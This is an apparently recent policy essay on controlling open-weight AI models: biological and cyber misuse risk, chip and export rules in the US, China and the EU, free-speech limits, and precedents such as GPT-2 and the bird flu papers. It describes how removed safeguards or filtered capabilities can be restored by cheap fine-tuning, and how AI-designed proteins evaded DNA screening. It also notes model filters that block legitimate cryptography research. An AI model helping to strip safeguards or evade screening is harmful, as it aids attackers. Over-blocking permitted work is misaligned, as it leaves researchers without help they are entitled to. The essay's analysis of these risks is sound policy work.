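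Other obstacles would have remained. A model cannot handle equipment, supply materials or make an impatient leader follow good advice. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, drew on a survey of weapons experts and concluded that AI's effect on weapons of mass destruction is so far "evolution" rather than revolution. They note that obtaining a dangerous material does not solve the technical problems of delivering it.

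Aum is only one group, and it was active before modern biotechnology made many laboratory techniques cheaper and easier. Its failure is good evidence that money and scientific degrees were not enough in the 1990s. It is weaker evidence of what a careful group with a capable adviser could do today.

### Open-weight models and biological design models

The Active Site trial and the developers' trials tested closed models, so they do not directly measure what people can do with open-weight ones, but they are still relevant. The Active Site participants used models without filters, as someone who downloads a model can. Open-weight models usually lag closed ones by three to ten months, so the best are now probably at least as capable as the models in that trial. If the same lag holds in biology, open-weight models could match Mythos 5 by early or mid-2027. The lag could be longer in biology, though,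 if developers filter dangerous material out of the training data.

OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is still one of the most thorough public studies of an open-weight model in this field, but it did not measure what novices could do in a laboratory. Running a trial like Active Site's with Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 would be much more informative about the models people can download now.

Biological design models raise a different problem. Developers train them on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures to predict how a sequence will behave or propose new ones. They are much less useful to a complete beginner than a chatbot, because somebody has to know what to ask for, then build and test the result. Scientists often publish them openly, and many are small enough for a university to run.

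In February 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of a very wide range of living things. They published the weights, code and training data, which excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This exclusion made the model much worse at predicting the genetic sequences of such viruses. Other researchers later restored part of this ability by fine-tuning it on data about viruses that infect people. As with language models, filtering training data slows down an expert who has suitable data but does not stop them.

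In September 2025, scientists reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The work could lead to new treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. It also shows that AI can help design a working virus, although this took an experienced team and extensive laboratory testing.

General models are starting to do some of this specialised work. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a genetic sequence design task that 57 skilled people had attempted. In one of its eight attempts, the model produced a better design than any of theirs. If a chatbot can do such work, or operate a design model for its user, people will need less expertise to get a design. They will still have to build and test it.

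### Whether defence can keep up

Amodei's argument for restricting the most dangerous models depends on attackers being able to move faster than defenders. In his July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, he worries that AI could let attackers turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, but most of the world waited much longer for doses.

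Delays early in an outbreak are extremely harmful because an infectious disease can spread a long way in a month. If the number of cases doubles every five days, it grows 64-fold in 30 days, so detecting the outbreak a month earlier would mean starting the response with one 64th as many cases. An epidemic cannot keep growing at that rate for a year, because people change their behaviour and fewer remain to be infected.

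The laboratory evidence does not yet support the first half of Amodei's claim for novices. However, he is talking about what sufficiently capable models may be able to do, which the trials cannot rule out. His point that defence is slow is much better established.

Supporters of open publication can reply that society can protect itself before a vaccine is ready. Many routes to a biological weapon would require an attacker to buy synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. A company can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also works against attackers using models they have already downloaded, whom new limits on publication cannot stop.

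Screening of DNA orders still has serious gaps. Many of the largest DNA companies screen voluntarily, but at the end of 2025 US law did not require every company to do so. An attacker needs only one careless supplier. In a test published in 2024, researchers ordered fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent the material.

AI could also make screening harder. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could alter harmful proteins so that screening software often missed the DNA that encodes them. They worked with the software's makers on improvements before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Anthropic tests whether its models can produce usable designs that get past screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, and the company doubts that the test is a good guide to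 what would work in a laboratory.

Other defences begin to work only after an attack. Health agencies can look for pathogens in sewage and in samples from travellers, but coverage varies greatly between countries, and many tests detect only known diseases. Governments stockpile vaccines and drugs for some known threats. Masks and other protective equipment could also help against an unknown disease, but many countries ran short of them in 2020.

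Better screening and surveillance would reduce the danger from every model, and are worth having even if AI turns out to add little. They are currently too incomplete to be the only protection. Anyone who relies on them to justify publishing a model with expert biological abilities needs to show that they will be ready before the release, or at least before an attacker could use the model.

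## Government controls on model weights and the chips behind them

Besides requiring companies to screen DNA orders, governments can try to control the models themselves, at several points between chip manufacturing and the use of a model. At each point, controls affect large companies much more than small groups.

| Where the control acts | How it works | Whom it reaches | How a small group could avoid it |
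|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences for advanced chips | Foreign developers that need thousands | Use gaming GPUs, or rent |
| Cloud computing | Identity checks, reports on large customers | Developers that rent large clusters | Rent a few chips for a few days |
| Training | Duties for runs above a set size | Developers of the largest models | Fine-tune a published model |
| Release | Licences or safety duties for publishing weights | Developers within the government's reach | Download a model published elsewhere |
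| Hosting | Orders to remove files or refuse customers | Download sites and companies that run models | Keep a private copy, or use a foreign host |
| Use | Bans on using certain models | Businesses that obey the law | Ignore the ban |

### Chips and rented computing

US chip controls have made computing scarce in China. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He also said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Most measured lags in ability are only three to ten months. Either Liang was pessimistic or Chinese developers have made up for much of the shortage in other ways.

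The shortage also gives Chinese companies reasons to publish. Besides those covered earlier, Cheung and Wang point out that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products directly to a model whose weights are public, which reduces dependence on Nvidia's software. Chip controls may therefore slow the training of the next Chinese model while encouraging the release of the current one. That could be a good trade if the main concern is the Chinese army, but it is less attractive if the concern is terrorism.

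A company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one in a data centre abroad. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model with potential for misuse. The US remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 also addresses chip rental.

Rules on renting chips work best against very large customers. At the per-chip speed of the nanochat run described earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 30,000 H100 GPUs for three months, which no cloud company could overlook. Retraining a small model on the biology that its developers had filtered out took two GPUs for 17 hours, about two million times less GPU time. A rule strict enough to catch that would also catch many students and small businesses. Someone who only wants to run GLM-5.3 needs one server with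 eight chips, and the cloud company can't tell from the rental what the customer is asking the model.

### Training thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold to define the developers it covers.

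A fixed compute threshold covers a smaller share of capable models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need only about 5 × 10^23 three years later. At 2.5-fold a year, it would need about 6 × 10^24. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that this is already happening. Governments can lower the threshold, but then they have to supervise many more developers.

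These rules can still give officials early warning of a powerful new model, but they don't affect someone who starts from published weights.

### American policy on releasing weights

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, its report, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with agreed thresholds, and act if a model crossed them. This was close to the marginal-risk approach of Kapoor and colleagues, except that the government would monitor the risks instead of relying on each developer to do so.

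Six months later, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It added new controls on chips and required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The licence requirement did not cover published weights or closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

The exemption meant that, under the framework, an American company would have needed permission to send its weights to one laboratory abroad, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The most capable models were all closed, so the department was mainly trying to stop foreign governments from obtaining them, and it judged that the benefits of open publication still outweighed the risks. US export rules also generally don't cover published information. But someone worried about misuse by small groups would have exempted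 the private transfer before the public one.

The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to Cheung and Wang, nothing has replaced it, and the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. They also cite Chinese legal scholars who noticed that posting weights on Hugging Face counts as publication under US law.

The government has considerable power over closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Six weeks later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi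 K3, and no letter to any company could have switched that model off for everyone. Khawam thinks export controls can still help with open weights, but only if they are applied at the right points.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and several companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step restricts which model weights a developer can publish. The leading Chinese developers are not among the six.

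### The proposal to ban Chinese models

Kimi K3 revived the idea of banning Chinese models, which would restrict hosting and use instead. On 20 July 2026 Axios reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, according to *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, Feng (2026) links Washington's concern to both the rapid progress of Chinese open-weight models and their growing use overseas. Cheung and Wang note that the discussion also covered a milder option, labels showing a model's country of origin. The industry letter and Amodei's statement, both covered earlier, responded to this debate. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban on open-weight models would look like and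 whether a government could carry it out.

The United States has banned foreign software before. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited sales of antivirus programs from the Russian company Kaspersky and stopped the company from sending updates to American customers. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so even customers who ignored the ban had a reason to switch. A ban on Kimi K3 would not give users the same reason to switch, because copies they had already downloaded would work as well as before.

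A ban on business use would also need to define a Chinese model, because some American companies sell products built on Chinese weights. If a company in Texas fine-tunes Kimi K3 on its own data, officials would have to decide whether the result is still Chinese, and heavy retraining can make the origin hard to prove. Companies that care about their reputation would probably comply anyway. Their compliance would reduce American dependence on Chinese developers and protect customers from any hidden faults in Chinese models, but the ban would do very little to stop attackers.

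Rules for hosting companies could do more against small groups. Most individuals would have to run a model as large as Kimi K3 on somebody else's machines. A company that runs the model for its customers can see their requests, keep a filter in place and close accounts. Governments could require every host in their territory to do this without banning the model. An attacker would then have to use a foreign host, or rent bare machines and install the model themselves. Renting and installing takes more skill and money, though not much of either for a group that can plan a serious attack.

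### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control.

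Early reports gave different impressions of how much this would restrict open models. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported limits on models above two trillion parameters, but easier treatment for open releases. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quoted an analyst saying the prohibited category included "core large models". Readers could easily have concluded that China was about to stop publishing its best models.

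The announcement's main text sets no size threshold and leaves the technical scope to an annex, but it excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a large model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The outright prohibition applies to models trained on "core data", the data that the state considers most sensitive. The use of "core" for both the technology and the data seems to have caused some of the confusion.

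Companies can still export restricted technology from China if they have a licence. According to Xinhua, the ministry explained that new open-source releases would get automatic licences, so companies could generally export as soon as they had filed. The licensing rules depend on how a model leaves the country.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
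| Its weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| Its developer publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version running on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Unpublished weights installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |

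Moonshot would need a licence, which the ministry could refuse, to put an unpublished copy of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro on a Singapore bank's own servers. If Moonshot publishes the weights, the licence is automatic and the bank can download them. The American framework of 2025 also treated a private transfer more strictly than publication. But the Commerce Department treated a foreigner's hosted access to Fable as an export, while China's draft does not regulate hosted access.

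So far, the draft has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then published and licensed models abroad, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the announcement, although the model is well above the size threshold.

Officials could later use the draft to tighten control over open models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. Registration gives officials advance notice of a release, and they could stop granting licences automatically or classify more technologies as prohibited. The draft would already prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict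 exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. GLM-5.3 is a general model that can help with both. If officials decided that publishing such a model counted as exporting a prohibited technology, the easier treatment for open source would no longer protect it.

The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that "non-state actors" who obtained the malicious-code technology could endanger China and other countries. Some Chinese scholars want stricter controls. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University for three levels of control. Developers of basic models would file a notice, developers of the most advanced models would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights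 could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had also discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

Beijing may currently tolerate the publication of model weights partly because of a weak argument. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already has stronger models. This is reasonable about rival states, but not about small groups, because they can rent a suitable server by the hour. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, since the state already monitors the platforms they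 would need to reach many people. He considers it entirely possible that the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks on Chinese interests will lead to one.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever those companies are based. They must document how they built a model, give information to businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2025, developers of free and open-source models have been exempt from the first two duties, because publishing the weights and explaining the model's design gives outsiders much of that information. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model. A licence that requires companies with very many users to get special permission, as Meta's Llama licences do, would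 not qualify.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning its abilities could cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not the weights are public. Openness is a good reason to excuse a company from transparency paperwork, but it does not make a dangerous model safer.

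The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for open-source models because compliance may be harder after release. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

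The rule given earlier for estimating training compute shows roughly which open-weight models the European threshold covers. The estimates below assume that each developer trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max. The true numbers may be higher or lower.

| Model | Active parameters | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
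| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 8.6 × 10^24 | Narrowly below |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | No |

GLM-5.3 could therefore fall just below the threshold, even though it can turn software flaws into working attacks. Its later reinforcement learning would add to the total and might push it over. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users. On the same estimates, none of the three models reaches 10^26, so China's draft would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro because of its parameter count, and could cover the other two only through their ability ranking.

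European law has real influence over companies that want European customers. A developer with no staff or sales in Europe could ignore a fine, although the Commission could still pressure the European companies that host its models. The Act also does not directly obstruct small groups, because a model that passes its tests is available to everyone, and one published in breach of the rules is already public.

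### Whether weights are protected speech

In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

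The closest precedents involve encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to put encryption software online, because it treated such software as a weapon. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it before publication. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so the 1999 ruling never became binding. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

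Weights are harder to defend on this ground, because nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers, as a programmer can by reading source code. The judges in Bernstein expressly left open whether the same protection covered object code, the version of a program that only machines can use. Weights resemble object code more than source code. But researchers do publish weights to communicate their results, and other researchers study them, as the work on emergent misalignment shows.

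The government could restrict weights even if they count as speech. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. The government could make a similar argument for restricting a model that helps design pathogens. The argument would be much weaker for a rule against every model above a certain size, or one that singled out models for their political views.

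Courts have long demanded safeguards when the government licenses speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick access to a judge, and it put the burden of proof on the censor. If the same rules applied to model weights, the government would have a short deadline for testing, and the developer could publish unless the government showed a court that the model was dangerous. These rules would make it harder for officials to hold up a company they dislike. But they would reverse the burden of proof that Özcan and colleagues prefer, and they could allow a model to be released because testers ran out of time.

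A ban on Chinese models could conflict with the First Amendment even though Moonshot, as a company in Beijing, has no rights under it, because Americans have some right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. A company that wants to run Moonshot's Kimi K3 because it is cheap would have a weaker claim than a reader of political pamphlets. A university that wants to study the model would have a stronger claim than the company.

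### What one country can achieve alone

No court decision would bring back copies already abroad. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on one portable drive, and someone with a fast home connection can download them in a few hours. American encryption controls had the same problem. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and people overseas were soon using it, although the controls stayed in place for years.

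A national control can only affect future releases, and its effect depends on who else publishes. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 31 points (about three months) behind the best closed model and 14 points (about six weeks at the same pace) ahead of Ergo, the best American open-weight model. If these gaps persist, stopping only American open-weight releases would not delay attackers, because the next Kimi model would still come out on schedule. Stopping only Chinese releases would delay attackers' access to each new level of ability by about six weeks.

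If both countries stopped, the delay would be much longer. The best model from the French company Mistral scores just over half as high as Kimi on Artificial Analysis's index. Six weeks is little time to build defences, but a year or more could allow substantial work on software repairs and DNA screening.

If the United States alone halted open-weight releases, it would leave open weights to Chinese developers, as Hedlin warns. China would give up the influence its open models have brought it if it halted releases alone. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other, even if some limits would make both safer.

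A narrow agreement seems more plausible than a general halt. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. Huang's proposed list overlaps with the international agreement on expert-level virology that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Such a limit would not affect most models, and neither country would gain much from letting terrorists have the models it did restrict. The two governments would have to agree on a test and trust each other's results. France, and any other country whose developers reached the same level, would also have to join, because a single release would defeat the agreement.

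## Limits on publishing research and teaching

An agreement between governments to withhold dangerous model weights would not cover the papers and lectures that explain how to build such models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) mainly ask whether publishing research with harmful uses does more to cause the harm or to prevent it. They consider only security, not the benefits to science and the economy, so research that helps attackers may still be worth publishing.

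### When publication helps attackers more

Publication adds nothing to an attacker's abilities if he would have discovered the finding himself or learned it from other attackers. It also adds nothing if he cannot understand or afford to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but could not have made it. Roughly:

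added chance of misuse = chance of being able to use the finding × chance of not getting it otherwise

In an example with invented numbers, publication adds 2 percentage points to the chance that an amateur can use a new method, because the amateur has a 2% chance of being able to use it and no other way to get it. Publication adds 20 points for a state that could certainly use the method but has an 80% chance of finding it anyway, and 54 points for a funded group with a 60% chance of being able to use it and a 10% chance of finding it. Which groups gain most also depends on what the researchers publish. An original insight mostly helps very capable groups, code helps weaker ones, and weights help people who can't pay for training.

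Defenders gain from publication if the finding is new to them and they can act on it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, but owners could fully protect themselves only by replacing the locks. Similarly, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against nuclear attack.

The table applies these factors to the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek published with R1, and to a typical flaw in a web browser.

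| Factor | DeepSeek's training method | Browser flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Rich laboratories probably would, but small groups would not | Often, since many people search for flaws |
| Can they use it? | Only with a strong base model and a lot of computing | Often quickly, especially with working attack code |
| Do defenders learn what to repair? | No, because the method is not a fault | Yes |
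| Can a repair spread cheaply? | There is nothing to repair | Yes, through automatic updates, though some users install them late |

Publishing a browser's security flaw usually helps defenders if the browser's maker has time to fix it first. Publishing a training method is harder to judge because the method improves a model at many tasks, both harmful and useful. Its effect on security depends on who builds models with it and whether they publish the weights.

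Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. One reason is that attacks using AI often exploit social habits, which nobody can update like software. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. This contrast with software has since weakened, because AI models can now turn a newly published security fix into an attack before many users install it.

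Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore the common argument that someone else will soon publish the same result, and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A researcher who follows this rule can't use others as an excuse to publish, but the others may still publish.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and code. It feared that people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped write the announcement. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and expected other researchers to reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. According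 to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized model. Two master's students at Brown University then published one. In *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues), the students report that they had no previous experience with language models. They adapted code from a similar model called Grover, and estimated that the training would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, which Google provided. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, so the students rebuilt the dataset from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they used.

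The students argued that withholding GPT-2 was pointless if they could reproduce it, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. Their success in reproducing it partly supports the first claim, but they relied on OpenAI's paper and Grover's published code. An attacker without those would have had much more to work out.

OpenAI released the full model in November. In a partner's survey, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

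This outcome does not show whether the caution worked or was unnecessary. The nine-month delay gave researchers time to test the model, with modest inconvenience to legitimate users. It could not have kept the technology scarce for long. By May 2024, people could use free software to train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

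### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a more serious dispute in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin led separate teams that altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

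In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The next month, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics replied that countries tested too few birds, too slowly, for this to give much warning. The US board had suggested giving the details only to people who needed them, but nobody had a workable system for choosing those people and keeping the information secret. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March, after seeing revised papers and new information, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's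 paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

No known attack has used the papers, though so few people attempt biological attacks that this is weak evidence that publication was safe. The episode shows how hard it is to remove details from a paper when defenders want the same details as attackers. The attempt to remove them also came late, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The US government later introduced controls at the funding stage. In 2014 it stopped funding some such experiments, and in 2017 it resumed funding those that passed a special review. A funding agency can refuse an experiment before there is anything to keep secret, which seems easier than suppressing a finished paper.

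### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard for attackers to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

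The statement says that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies urge everyone to switch to those standards and plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors support treating the cases differently, because an attacker could have done little with the July results.

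Partial disclosure also suits the December findings better than the bird flu papers. A bank can adopt the new standards without knowing how the old ones fail, whereas a health agency looking for dangerous mutations has to know what they are. But replacing cryptography in the world's software and devices takes years, and two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may find them before the work is finished. New encryption also won't protect messages that a spy has already copied and can decrypt later.

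Vague warnings also have drawbacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Outsiders can't check the claims or easily tell which systems to replace first. The announcement may also encourage rivals to look for the weaknesses, but without it few organisations would have hurried to switch.

Officials soon considered restricting the research itself. The US National Security Agency (NSA) might require security clearances for sensitive work and limit what commercial AI users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that the agency could see findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the results, according to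 an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted.

By 8 December Anthropic had also forbidden customers to use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) objects that such limits will obstruct the people designing replacements for that cryptography, and that large companies will probably negotiate exceptions while small ones cannot. Anthropic concedes that its filters may block some legitimate work, including number theory, but expects them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That figure is not very reassuring, because academic cryptographers could be such a small share of Claude's users that they would lose much of the help they rely on even if the estimate is correct.

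The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts keeping a discovery secret while defenders prepare, but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that. Castro (2026) similarly warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. Their argument is strong for research that leads to repairs, but weaker for letting every customer use the best available model to look for attacks, since some customers would not report what they found.

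### Proposals to ban research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of AI escaping human control, has drafted one of the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The prohibition would cover new runs as large as the one that produced DeepSeek's R1.

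The treaty would also restrict research that could greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the computing it needs, as well as work on better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Governments could not support banned research, and the draft mentions "teaching" and "publishing". Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

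Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think limits on computing would fail without them. They use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then escape monitoring. If the computing needed fell to a sixth each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the same drop would take about two and a half years.

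Under the draft treaty, inspectors would interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, a group that governments could plausibly track. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small team with ordinary computers would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not currently have the political will for such a treaty. It is mainly meant to prevent a superintelligent AI from taking control, so someone worried only about terrorism would have less reason to accept its drawbacks.

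Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release and later co-founded Anthropic, once argued for regulating large training runs. In remarks that Willison (2024) quoted, he warned that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give back powers. His warning applies especially to a body that could keep adding to its list of banned research.

### Whether anyone wants to restrict courses

Almost nobody seriously proposes restricting AI courses, not even the leading supporters of limits on model weights. MIRI's draft comes closest, because it would restrict research that advances AI. It might ban an advanced seminar on new ways to train models more cheaply, but probably not an introductory course on familiar methods.

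Governments mostly want more AI teaching. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to promote it in American schools, and Beijing began requiring at least eight hours a year in its schools. Restrictions on teaching usually concern who may enrol. Britain, for example, requires many foreign postgraduates to get security clearance before studying subjects with military uses.

Restricting ordinary courses would also do little to prevent misuse by small groups, who can download far better models than a course would teach them to build. It would make more sense to restrict tutorials on removing a model's safeguards, but the methods are already available in papers and free software.

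### Legal and practical obstacles

A lecture is much more clearly speech than a file of model weights is, so American courts would probably be very sceptical of a law against teaching AI. But they accept some narrow limits on teaching. Federal law forbids teaching someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated foreign terrorist organisations, even in peaceful skills. Neither rule would stop an instructor from putting a general AI course online.

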